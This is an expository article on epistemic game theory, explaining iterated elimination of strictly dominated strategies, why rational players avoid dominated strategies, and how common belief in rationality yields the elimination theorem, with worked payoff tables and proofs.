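# Common knowledge of rationality and the iterated elimination of dominated strategies: what the proof establishes and what it assumes

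## Games, dominated strategies and repeated elimination

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on the choices of all. The parties, called players, may be people playing cards, firms setting prices, states or computer programs. Theorists usually assume that players are rational. Since the 1980s, researchers in a branch called epistemic game theory have worked out what follows when players also know, or believe, that the others are rational.

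The central result of that branch is the elimination theorem, which Zvesper and Apt (2010) proved from axioms in *Proof-theoretic Analysis of Rationality for Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*. The elimination procedure removes every option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do, then repeats this on the smaller game until no such option remains. Suppose that every player chooses as well as possible given what he or she believes, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Then no player will pick an option that the procedure removes.

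This statement has the form "if A, then B", so a mathematician can prove it without finding any player who satisfies A. What the proof shows depends on exactly what A and B are, and stating them requires a few definitions.

### Strategies, payoffs and dominance

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives each player a numerical payoff for every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices.

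A player's payoffs represent how she ranks the outcomes of a game, and that ranking can depend on more than money. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, uses the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal" with $100,000 at stake. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that player gets everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, stealing is never worse for her and sometimes better. If she values a fair division and wishes Steven well, she may rank the outcomes so that splitting is better whatever he does. Payoffs can record either ranking, so a rational player in this theory need not be greedy. Only the order of the payoffs matters unless a player is uncertain, in which case their sizes matter too, because she averages them using the probabilities she assigns.

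A pure strategy is one of a player's options. A mixed strategy is a random choice among them, such as tossing a coin between two of them, and its payoff is the average of the options' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

A strategy is strictly dominated when some alternative gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. It is weakly dominated when some alternative never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one in at least one case. For a selfish Sarah, splitting is only weakly dominated, because she gets nothing either way if Steven steals. For the fair-minded Sarah, stealing is strictly dominated.

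A strategy can be strictly dominated by a mixture of other strategies even when no single strategy dominates it. Suppose a player has three options against an opponent who goes left or right. The first yields 3 against left and 0 against right, the second yields 0 against left and 3 against right, and the third yields 1 in both cases. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin yields 1.5 on average whichever way the opponent goes, so the third is strictly dominated.

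A best response is a strategy whose payoff is at least as high as that of any other, given what the player believes about the other players' choices. As in most of this literature, Zvesper and Apt call a player rational if she plays a best response to her own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day because she trusted a bad forecast is rational in this sense.

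### Elimination in a game with nine outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) applies the procedure to a small game. Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and each cell gives both players' payoffs.

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **y** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **z** | Ann 0, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |

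Bob's column r gives him 0 in every row, while l gives him 3, 1 or 4, so l strictly dominates r. Column c does not strictly dominate r, because both give him 0 if Ann plays z. At this stage none of Ann's rows is strictly dominated. Even row z gives her 4 against r, her highest payoff in the table.

Once r is deleted, z is strictly dominated, because it pays Ann 0 against both l and c, while x pays her 3 and 1 and y pays her 1 and 3. After z is deleted too, no remaining strategy is dominated, because x is Ann's best response to l and y to c, while l is Bob's best response to x and c to y. Ann is left with x and y and Bob with l and c, so four of the nine outcomes remain.

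Bob will avoid r if he is rational, whatever anyone else thinks. Ann, though also rational, gives up z only because she is sure that Bob is rational. If she thought he was likely to play r by mistake, z would be a sensible gamble.

Elimination also does not determine what Ann and Bob should play. Both prefer x with l or y with c, where each gets 3. But Ann may play x expecting l while Bob plays c expecting y, and then each gets 1. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and further elimination cannot rule this outcome out. Ruling it out would require their expectations about each other to be correct, which the theorem does not guarantee.

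In other games, repeated elimination leaves each player with a single strategy. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives an example that goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling. Two vendors each choose one of eleven spots along a road, with one customer at every spot, and each customer goes to the nearer vendor. Standing at an end of the road is strictly dominated by standing one spot further in. Once both ends are deleted, the spots next to them become the ends of a shorter road and are dominated in turn. After five rounds, only the middle spot is left for both vendors.

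### A game with no last round

Elimination must end when players choose among whole-numbered spots on a finite road, but it may never end when they choose from a continuum. One game of the second kind shows the structure of the theorem more clearly than a small payoff table does.

Two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, fractions allowed. Each loses points equal to the square of the distance between their number and two thirds of the other's. If Bob picks 60, Ann's target is 40, so she loses nothing by picking 40, 9 points by picking 43 and 100 points by picking 50. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had subjects play sixteen similar games, all solvable by repeated elimination.

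Bob cannot pick more than 100, so Ann's target cannot lie above 66.7. Any number above 66.7 is then further from the target than 66.7 itself, whatever Bob does, which makes it strictly dominated. The same goes for Bob. Once both have discarded everything above 66.7, no target can lie above two thirds of that, which is 44.4, and the numbers between 44.4 and 66.7 become strictly dominated in their turn. The next ceiling is 29.6. After k rounds nothing remains above

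100 × (2/3)^k,

which comes to 13.2 after five rounds and 1.7 after ten. Everything at or below the ceiling does remain, because any such number is the best response to one and a half times itself, and the other player could still have picked that in the round before.

The elimination has no final round. Round 23 eliminates 0.01, and for any positive number, however small, one can calculate the round that eliminates it. Only 0 survives every round, because it is the best response to 0.

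Each further round of elimination requires one more level of belief about rationality. Ann's own rationality guarantees that she picks at most 66.7. To guarantee that she picks at most 44.4, she must also believe that Bob is rational, and for 29.6 she must also believe that Bob believes that she is rational, and so on. After any finite number of rounds she could still pick some number above 0, which is why the theorem assumes common knowledge of rationality. Informally, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end; the exact definition comes later. Common knowledge of rationality includes every level, so it implies that both players will pick exactly 0.

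### The prize contest is a different game

In a similar game, a whole group plays and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, made it famous with a series of experiments, and teachers often use it to illustrate the argument of the last few paragraphs. It does not quite fit that argument, because the prize is all or nothing. If Ann plays against nine people who all pick 10, she gets zero whether she picks 66.7 or 90. So 66.7 only weakly dominates 90, as Nagel pointed out in a footnote, and the eliminations that lead down to 0 remove weakly dominated strategies.

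Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, analysed the contest using only the premises of the elimination theorem. They found that if players may pick any real number up to 100, every number except 100 is a best response to some set of picks by the others. If everybody else picks 91, for instance, Ann's 90 wins her the whole prize, which is the most she can get. Picking 91 is likewise a best response for someone who expects everybody else to pick 92, and so on up towards 100. Common knowledge of rationality, taken strictly, therefore rules out almost no picks in this contest.

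If players must pick whole numbers, strict elimination does remove choices, but only one per round. A mixed strategy that picks 99 nearly always and each lower number occasionally strictly dominates 100. Whenever 100 would earn a share of the prize, 99 would win it outright, and whenever 100 would earn nothing, at least one lower number would earn something. The same argument then eliminates 99, then 98, and so on. When the fraction is two thirds and there are at least four players, the process stops after 99 rounds with both 0 and 1 remaining. Seel and Tsakas concluded that the usual classroom argument is the wrong way to compute the prediction, and they seem to be right.

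With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 weakly dominates every other choice. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, used this version because a player can see that 0 is a winning choice without thinking about what the other believes. It therefore doesn't test common knowledge. The squared-distance game avoids all of these complications, because any extra distance lowers a player's payoff and ties of this kind cannot arise.

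### Whether the order of removal matters

We can eliminate spots from both ends of the vendors' road at once, or eliminate the whole left side, spot by spot, before touching the right. Either way, only the middle remains. If the result depended on the order, "the strategies that survive" would not refer to a definite set, and the theorem would have no clear content.

In a finite game, the order of strict elimination does not affect which strategies survive. Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, credits Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel with the proof for dominance by pure strategies and gives his own short argument that also covers mixtures. His argument relies on the fact that a strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated whatever one removes before it. Suppose that strategy A strictly dominates strategy B. Removing some of the opponents' strategies leaves fewer cases in which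 A has to do better. If A itself is removed, some C must do better than A in every remaining case, so C also does better than B. C may be removed in turn, but because the game is finite, this chain must end at a strategy that is still available. (If A is a mixture, one replaces each removed strategy in it with whatever dominated it.) Delaying a removal therefore never prevents it, so every order leaves the same strategies. Under weak dominance, the order can change which strategies survive.

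Iterated elimination can fail in infinite games. Apt's primer gives a simple example in which each player names a natural number and receives that number as payoff, so every choice is strictly dominated by any larger one. Removing all dominated strategies at once leaves nothing. The rules also allow removing all of them except 0, which leaves 0 as the supposed solution even though it is the worst choice in the game. This happens because the procedure no longer considers the deleted strategies that dominated 0.

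The squared-distance game does not have this defect, although it too has infinitely many strategies and so is not covered by the finite argument. Crescenzi (2025), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, proved that deleted strategies can safely be ignored in later rounds when the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs upper semicontinuous. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Payoffs are upper semicontinuous if the payoff at a point is never below the level that nearby payoffs approach. The interval from 0 to 100 and the squared distance meet both conditions, so 0 is the only survivor whatever the order of elimination. Crescenzi's proof concerns dominance by pure strategies, but allowing mixtures would eliminate nothing more in this game, because the average loss from a random pick equals the loss from picking its mean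 for certain, plus the variance.

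## Why a rational player avoids dominated strategies

Iterated elimination uses only the payoffs of a game, while the elimination theorem is about players who best-respond to their beliefs. Connecting the two requires showing that such a player never picks a strictly dominated strategy, which is easy. It is harder to explain why players should have probabilistic beliefs and which strategies can be best responses to them.

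### From consistent preferences to probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard answer to the first of these in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He did not assume that people carry probabilities in their heads. He started from their preferences between acts, where an act is anything that has a definite consequence in each possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home is an act: its consequence is free hands if the day is dry and a soaking if it rains. Savage then laid down conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences:

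- She can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive: if she likes the first at least as much as the second and the second at least as much as the third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states do not affect her choice between the acts. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it whichever event brings it about.
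- If she would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for a small prize, she would also rather bet on rain for a large one.
- She is not indifferent between everything, and she can divide the states so finely that changing the consequence in any one fragment never reverses a strict preference.

Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had given every event a probability and every consequence a number, its utility, and then picked the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Her preferences determine the probabilities completely. They determine the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. (A further axiom covers acts with infinitely many consequences.)

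The condition about fine division requires infinitely many states, but Bob's choice between left and right supplies only two. One can add events such as coin tosses to the description of the world, or use the version in Anscombe and Aumann's *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). They let the consequences be lotteries with known odds, and require that a preference between two acts stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third act. Their theorem works with finitely many states, so it suits a payoff table better.

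Real people break these axioms in predictable ways. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example has an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No probability of black fits both choices, since the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above one third.

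The axioms constrain how a person's preferences relate to one another, but they don't require her probabilities to match the facts or imply that the other players obey the axioms too. To apply Savage's theory to games, Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, also had to assume that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and that it is common knowledge that everybody satisfies the axioms. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey made the same point as a criticism. As Isaac Levi recounts in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they observed that no norm of rationality prescribes how a player should arrive at probabilities for other people's moves. Whether the others maximise expected utility is an empirical question for her, as is what they want.

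### Which strategies some belief can support

Suppose Ann has three options against Bob's two, with these payoffs for her:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 2 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 |

If the row player is certain that Bob will choose left, she should play U, and if she is certain he will choose right, she should play M. D is best in neither case. But if she gives left a probability p, then U yields 2p on average, M yields 2(1 − p) and D yields 1. At p = 1/2 all three are equally good, so D is a best response, but at every other value of p, U or M does better. Zvesper and Apt use the same payoffs to distinguish being a best response from not being strictly dominated. Their language contains no probabilities, so a best response must be best against some single combination of opposing choices. D fails that test although no other row strictly dominates it, but it passes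 if one adds Bob's mixed strategies to the game as choices in their own right.

If D's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9 in both columns, D is no longer a best response to any belief, because the larger of 2p and 2(1 − p) is never below 1. D also becomes strictly dominated, since an even mixture of U and M yields 1 on average in each column.

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a finite game a strategy is strictly dominated, possibly by a mixture, exactly when it is not a best response to any belief. Related results appeared earlier in statistics, where Abraham Wald linked undominated decision rules to rules that are optimal under some probability distribution.

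One direction has a short proof. Suppose a mixture gives Ann a higher payoff than D against each of Bob's choices. Then its expected payoff is also higher, whatever probabilities she assigns to those choices. That expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies in the mixture, so at least one of them must beat D, and D is not a best response. Ann doesn't need to randomize. When D's payoff is 0.9, she plays U if she thinks left is more likely and M if she thinks right is more likely. We need the mixture only to prove that one of the two is better than D whatever she believes.

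For the other direction, we must find a belief for each undominated strategy that makes it a best response. We can plot each strategy as a point, with its payoff against left on the horizontal axis and its payoff against right on the vertical axis. U is at (2, 0), M at (0, 2) and D at (1, 1). Mixtures fill in the space between the points, so the strategies and their mixtures form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The points that beat D in both columns form a second convex set, the open quadrant above D and to its right. If no mixture dominates D, the two sets do not overlap.

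The separating hyperplane theorem implies that if two convex sets in the plane do not overlap, a straight line can be drawn with one set on each side of it. Here the line must pass through D, which belongs to the first set and is the corner of the second. So there are weights a and b, not both zero, such that the sum a × (payoff against left) + b × (payoff against right) is no larger at any available point than at D, and no smaller anywhere in the quadrant than at D. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends upwards and to the right without limit, and going far enough in the direction with the negative weight would make the sum smaller than at D. Dividing both weights by their total turns them into probabilities, which form a belief under which no option has a higher expected payoff than D.

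In the example, the line runs through U, D and M, and the weights are one half each. If D is at (0.9, 0.9), the point (1, 1) lies inside the quadrant and no such line exists. When Bob has more columns, the same argument works in a space with one dimension per column.

Pearce used a different argument, based on a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives a proof of this kind. D's payoff is subtracted from every entry in Ann's table, so that each entry shows what she gains by not playing D, and Bob tries to keep that gain as small as possible. If D is a best response to no belief, then for every mixture Bob might use, Ann has a reply with a positive gain. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, Ann then has a single mixture that secures a positive gain against everything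 Bob can do, so it strictly dominates D. When D's payoff is 0.9, the gains are 1.1 and −0.9 for U, and −0.9 and 1.1 for M, and the even mixture secures 0.1.

The elimination theorem uses only the easy direction, because it needs to rule out just the dominated strategies. The hard direction guarantees that elimination does not stop too early. If rational players also avoided some undominated strategy, the theorem would still be true, but it would rule out fewer strategies than it could.

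In infinite games, a strategy can be undominated even though it is never a best response. Suppose Ann can either stay out, for a payoff of 0, or name a whole number. If she names a number, she wins 1 if Bob's number is no higher than hers and loses 1 if it is higher. Whatever probabilities she assigns to Bob's numbers, she can name one high enough that she will probably win, so staying out is never a best response. But no mixture of numbers dominates staying out, because Bob can always name a number high enough to make her lose on average. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, proved that the equivalence holds when strategy sets are compact and payoffs vary continuously with the others' choices. The squared-distance game of the last section meets these conditions.

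A player who randomises can choose badly even when each pure strategy in the mixture is a best response to some belief. Battigalli (2025) states in *Justifiability and Dominance* that a mixture is optimal under a belief exactly when every pure strategy in it is optimal under that same belief, and two strategies may never be optimal under the same one. In an example from Echenique and Friedenberg's *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (2026), U pays 4 against left and 0 against centre, M pays 0 and 4, and D pays 2.1 against both. Bob also has a third column, against which U and M both pay 4, but it is eliminated in the first round. After that, U and M are each still a best response to some belief, but tossing a fair coin between them yields an expected payoff of 2 against either remaining column, which is less than the 2.1 from D.

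An observer who sees Ann play U therefore cannot tell whether she chose it or drew it from a dominated mixture. Echenique and Friedenberg found that this complication has a limited effect in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. If elimination of pure strategies ends after n rounds, elimination of mixed strategies ends after n or n + 1 rounds.

### What the lemma assumes about beliefs

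In the easy half of the proof, Ann weighs both strategies with the same probabilities, so she has to believe that Bob's choice does not depend on hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating.

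Suppose, though, that Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability q if she cooperates and with probability r if she defects. Cooperating then gives her 3q on average, and defecting gives her 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r, so she does better by cooperating whenever q exceeds r by more than one third. If she is sure that Bob will match her choice, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Savage's framework excludes such cases because it requires the probability of a state to be the same whichever act she chooses. This requirement is reasonable for most simultaneous choices by strangers, but it is a real restriction where players can predict or copy one another.

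A different assumption enters with three or more players. Ann chooses u or d, Bob chooses l or r, and Charles chooses x, y or z. Charles's payoffs, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, depend on the others as follows:

| | u and l | u and r | d and l | d and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **y** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **z** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

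If Charles thinks that the others will play either u with l or d with r, each with probability one half, then x and z each give him an expected payoff of 1.5, and y gives him 2. So y is a best response, and by the lemma nothing strictly dominates it.

If Charles must treat Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, no belief makes y a best reply. Let α be the probability he assigns to Ann playing u and β the probability he assigns to Bob playing l. His expected payoff is 3α from x, 3(1 − α) from z, and 2αβ + 2(1 − α)(1 − β) from y. The payoff from y is an average of 2α and 2(1 − α), with weights β and 1 − β, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The better of x and z yields one and a half times that larger number, so it always yields more than y.

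Game theorists disputed whether Charles may hold the correlated belief. Bernheim thought that correlation had no place in a purely non-cooperative game, where the players choose separately, so his rationalizable strategies can be fewer than those that survive elimination. But Charles can have correlated beliefs about Ann's and Bob's choices even if they choose separately. He may think that the same teacher taught them the game, and taught them either u and l or d and r, but not know which. Each choice is then evidence about the other, although neither influences the other. That is reason enough to allow the correlation, and most later work does.

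The elimination theorem still holds when players' beliefs may be correlated. A strictly dominated strategy does worse than the strategy that dominates it against every combination of the others' choices, so it does worse under every belief about them, correlated or not. Only the hard half of the lemma needs correlated beliefs, because the separating hyperplane gives probabilities for combinations of choices, and the argument does not show that these factor into separate probabilities for Ann's and Bob's choices.

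### Rationality without expected utility

Domination by a mixture depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Suppose the payoffs in the table with D at 0.9 are in thousands of dollars, and Ann is cautious, so her utility is the square root of each payoff. U and M then give her a utility of 1.41 or 0, and D gives 0.95 for certain. Under the 50/50 belief, U and M each have an expected utility of only 0.71, so D is now her best response, although she still ranks the sums of money in the same order.

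The theorem assumes that players reason about one another's payoffs, so they would have to know one another's attitudes to risk. Bonanno, in a 2015 handbook chapter, warns that this step is "not an innocuous move", and first uses a weaker standard of rationality based only on how players rank outcomes. Under this standard, a player is irrational only if some single alternative strategy would give her a better outcome in every case she considers possible. Common belief in this kind of rationality leads to iterated elimination in which only pure strategies count as dominators. Chen, Long and Luo took a similar approach to infinite games in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (2007).

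Tilman Börgers took an intermediate approach in *Pure Strategy Dominance* (1993), assuming that players maximise expected utility but know only how the others rank the outcomes. He asked which strategies are optimal for at least one belief and at least one set of utilities that respects the ranking. Suppose one option gives a payoff of 0 in both columns, a second gives 1 in the left column and 0 in the right, and a third gives 0 in the left and 1 in the right. Neither the second nor the third strictly dominates the first, since each ties with it in one column. Under Bonanno's weaker standard, a player who thinks both columns possible may therefore choose the first. Börgers's standard excludes it, because any belief gives positive probability to at least one column, and the option that gives 1 in that column is then better. D at 0.9 survives Börgers's test, as the square-root calculation shows.

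People who choose as in Ellsberg's urn require another change. One theory has them hold a range of probabilities and pick the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. If Ann regards every probability of left as possible, U and M can each give her as little as 0, whereas D guarantees 0.9. She plays D, although an even mixture of U and M strictly dominates it, unless she can toss a coin to choose between U and M and values the guaranteed average of 1. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) examines what dominance should mean for such players. They still avoid anything that a pure strategy strictly dominates, since the better strategy has the higher expected payoff under every probability in the range.

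### Do the axioms fit games at all?

Mariotti (1995) objected in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?* that two of Savage's least controversial requirements, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory. He traced the conflict to the framework of states and acts itself.

A small example shows how such a conflict can arise. Ann can play a, which pays 2 against left and 0 against right, or b, which pays 1 against both. Bob earns more by going left whichever she picks, so she expects left and prefers a. Now suppose she also has a third option that pays 3 against both, and Bob earns more by going right if she takes it. She will take it, and Bob, who can work this out, will go right. In the new game she prefers b to a, although the payoffs of a and b have not changed. Savage's ranking covers all conceivable acts at once, including those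 nobody offers, and keeps the states fixed. But when the state is another person's choice, it can change with the acts on offer.

A defender can answer that each game is a separate decision problem, in which Ann has fixed probabilities for Bob's choice and can use them to rank imaginary acts. But nobody could observe those rankings by offering her the acts, because the offer would change the game. In *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2009), Aumann and Jacques Drèze accepted that the standard construction of subjective probability does not apply to an adversary's choices, and proposed one that does. Mariotti's *Decisions in games* (1997) argued instead for exempting games from Bayesian rationality. Frahm's *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) raises the related objection that the Bayesian approach treats uncertainty about what another player will decide as if it were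 missing information.

None of this affects the lemma, which is a theorem about payoffs and weights. Most proofs of the elimination theorem simply define a rational player as someone who maximises expected utility under some belief. If Mariotti is right, though, there is less reason to expect every sensible player to meet that definition.

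## Common knowledge of rationality and the elimination theorem

The lemma from the last section concerns one player and her beliefs about the others' choices, so it accounts only for the first round of elimination. As Ann's row z showed, later rounds also depend on what players believe about one another's rationality. Game theorists model such beliefs using either states or types.

### Beliefs as sets of states

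A belief model of a game lists states, each describing one way things could be. In each state, every player has a choice and a possibility set, which contains the states she thinks might be the actual one. Robert Aumann introduced models of this kind into game theory in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

An event is a set of states. The event that Bob plays l, for instance, consists of all the states in which he does. A player believes an event if every state in her possibility set belongs to it. In symbols,

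Bᵢ(E) = {w : Pᵢ(w) ⊆ E},

where Pᵢ(w) is player i's possibility set in state w and ⊆ means "is contained in". The states in which Ann believes E form an event too, so Bob can have a belief about it, and Ann can have a belief about his. One definition therefore covers every order of belief.

Possibility sets must meet two conditions. They are never empty, so nobody believes a contradiction, and a player's possibility set is the same in every state she considers possible, so she is certain of what she believes. Her possibility set may still leave out the actual state, in which case some of her beliefs are false. Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, use the term "knowledge" only when the possibility set always contains the actual state. Whatever a player knows is then true, and her possibility sets divide the states into separate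 cells, so that she knows which cell she is in but not which state within it.

Most models also assume that a player is certain of her own choice, so she must make the same choice in every state she considers possible. Adding a probability distribution over the states in each possibility set allows for degrees of belief, and "believes" then means "gives probability one to". A player is rational in a state if her choice there is a best response to the beliefs she has there. The states in which everyone is rational form an event, and the players can have beliefs about it, as they can about any other event.

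A game from Bonanno's handbook chapter shows how this works.

| | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Ann 6, Bob 3 | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 4, Bob 1 | Ann 3, Bob 0 |
| **B** | Ann 5, Bob 4 | Ann 6, Bob 3 | Ann 0, Bob 2 | Ann 5, Bob 1 |
| **C** | Ann 5, Bob 0 | Ann 3, Bob 2 | Ann 6, Bob 1 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| **D** | Ann 2, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 3 | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 6, Bob 1 |

Iterated elimination removes h (because of g), then D (because of C), then g (because of f), then C (because of A), and leaves A, B, e and f. Bonanno's model of the game has five states:

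| State | Ann plays | Bob plays | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | e | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | e | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A | g | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | D | g | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | D | h | 5 | 5 |

In state 3, Ann thinks the state is 2, so she expects Bob to play e. Against e, A gives her 6, the most she can get. Bob thinks the state is 4, so he expects Ann to play D. Against D, g gives him 3, and no other strategy gives him more. Both are rational, but each is wrong about the other's choice.

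### Common belief and common knowledge

Let B(E) be the event that everyone believes E. Applying B again gives the event that everyone believes that everyone believes E, and so on. An event is common belief in a state if that state belongs to every event in the series:

CB(E) = B(E) ∩ B(B(E)) ∩ B(B(B(E))) ∩ …

The sign ∩ stands for the states that two events have in common. Common knowledge has the same definition, with knowledge in place of belief.

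In Bonanno's model, both players are rational in states 2, 3 and 4. In state 1, Ann plays B although she expects e, against which A would give her a higher payoff. In state 5, Bob plays h although he expects D, against which f and g would give him a higher payoff. In states 2 and 3, Ann believes that both players are rational, and Bob believes this in states 3 and 4, so they both believe it only in state 3. Neither player has a possibility set contained in {3}, so neither believes in any state that they both believe it. Rationality is therefore not common belief in any of the five states.

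An equivalent definition of common belief avoids checking the infinite series item by item. Call an event evident if everyone believes it whenever it occurs. Then E is common belief in a state exactly when the state belongs to some evident event F throughout which everyone believes E. Suppose there is such an F. Wherever F occurs, everyone believes F, and F implies that everyone believes E, so everyone believes that everyone believes E. Since this is true throughout F, repeating the step gives every higher order. Conversely, if E is common belief, then CB(E) can serve as F, because someone who believes every item in the series believes the whole series. For knowledge, it is enough that F is evident and that E is true throughout F.

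Under these definitions, a common belief that everyone is rational must be true, although common beliefs in general can be false. As Bonanno notes, a player who is certain of her own choice and her own beliefs cannot be wrong about whether her choice is a best response to her beliefs. So if everyone believes that everyone is rational, each player is right about herself, and all of them are rational. Apt and Zvesper do not require players to be certain of their own choices, so their theorem must also assume that the common belief in rationality is true.

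### Types

John Harsanyi introduced the other notation in 1967–68 for games whose players may not know one another's payoffs. It describes each player's beliefs separately. Ann's first-order belief assigns probabilities to Bob's choices. Her second-order belief assigns probabilities to combinations of his choices and his first-order beliefs, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a player's beliefs must cover an opponent's choices and beliefs jointly, because whether a choice is rational depends on the beliefs of the person making it. In the game with rows x, y, z and columns l, c, r, suppose Ann thinks that Bob is equally likely to play l or c, and equally likely to expect x or y. She may think that he plays l when he expects x and c when he expects y, which would be rational, or that he does the reverse, which would not. The separate probabilities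 for his choices and his expectations are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether she thinks he is rational.

A type is a label for a whole hierarchy of this kind. For each type of Ann, the model gives probabilities for pairs that consist of a choice by Bob and a type of Bob. Each type of Bob comes with probabilities for Ann's choices and types, so one can work out the higher orders step by step. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, cite a theorem that if the levels of a hierarchy agree with one another, they already determine the player's beliefs about the others' entire hierarchies, so one doesn't have to specify those beliefs separately.

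The following model has two types for Ann and three for Bob. It comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia, with the probabilities for a2 changed because y and z tie under the original ones.

| Type | Expects | Best responses |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | (l, b1) and (c, b1), ½ each | x and y, 2 each |
| **a2** | (c, b1) with ¼, (r, b2) with ¾ | z, 3 |
| **b1** | (x, a1) and (y, a1), ½ each | l and c, 2 each |
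| **b2** | (x, a1), (y, a1), (x, a2) and (y, a2), ¼ each | l and c, 2 each |
| **b3** | (x, a1) and (z, a2), ½ each | l, 3.5 |

We now keep only the pairs of a choice and a type in which the choice is a best response. Ann's are x or y with a1, and z with a2. Bob's are l or c with b1 or b2, and l with b3. All five types remain, since each has a best response.

The next step removes every type that gives positive probability to a pair outside this list. Type a2 is removed because it gives probability ¾ to Bob playing r, which is never a best response. Type b2 is removed because it gives positive probability to Ann playing x or y when her type is a2, for which z is the best choice. Bob has the same first-order belief under b1 and b2, that x and y are equally likely, but under b2 he thinks Ann may be making a mistake.

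Type b3 remains because the pairs (x, a1) and (z, a2) were both on the list. If Bob is of type b3, he believes that Ann is rational, but he thinks she may be playing z because she expects him to play r. So he does not believe that she believes he is rational. With a2 gone, the pair (z, a2) is no longer on the list, and b3 gives it probability ½, so b3 drops out in the next round. Types a1 and b1 assign probability only to each other, so repeating the test never removes them. Their best responses are x, y, l and c, the same strategies that survive iterated elimination.

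Bob may also play l under b2 or b3, so an observer who sees him choose a surviving strategy cannot conclude that he satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

### Why each order of belief removes one more round

The general proof works like the example. It uses induction, which means showing that a claim is true at the first step and that it passes from each step to the next. Take a finite game, and in every round remove all the strictly dominated strategies of all players. Define levels as follows:

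- A strategy and a type form a level-1 pair if the strategy is a best response to the type's beliefs.
- They form a pair of level m + 1 if they already form a level-m pair and the type gives probability one to the other players' being at level m.

Level 1 is rationality. Level 2 adds the belief that the others are rational, and each further level adds the belief that the others meet the previous level. The claim is that if a player's strategy and type together meet level m, the strategy survives m rounds of elimination.

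For m = 1, the claim follows from the easy half of the lemma, since a best response to some belief is not strictly dominated and so survives the first round. Now suppose the claim is true for m, and take a pair of level m + 1. The type gives probability one to the others' being at level m and so, by the induction hypothesis, to their playing strategies that survived m rounds. The player's own strategy also survived m rounds, because her pair is at level m as well. Since her strategy is a best response to a belief over strategies still in the game, the same half of the lemma implies that nothing strictly dominates it in the game left after m rounds, so it survives round m + 1.

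By the elimination theorem, if players are rational and commonly believe that they all are, then every strategy they play survives every round of elimination, because every pair is at every level.

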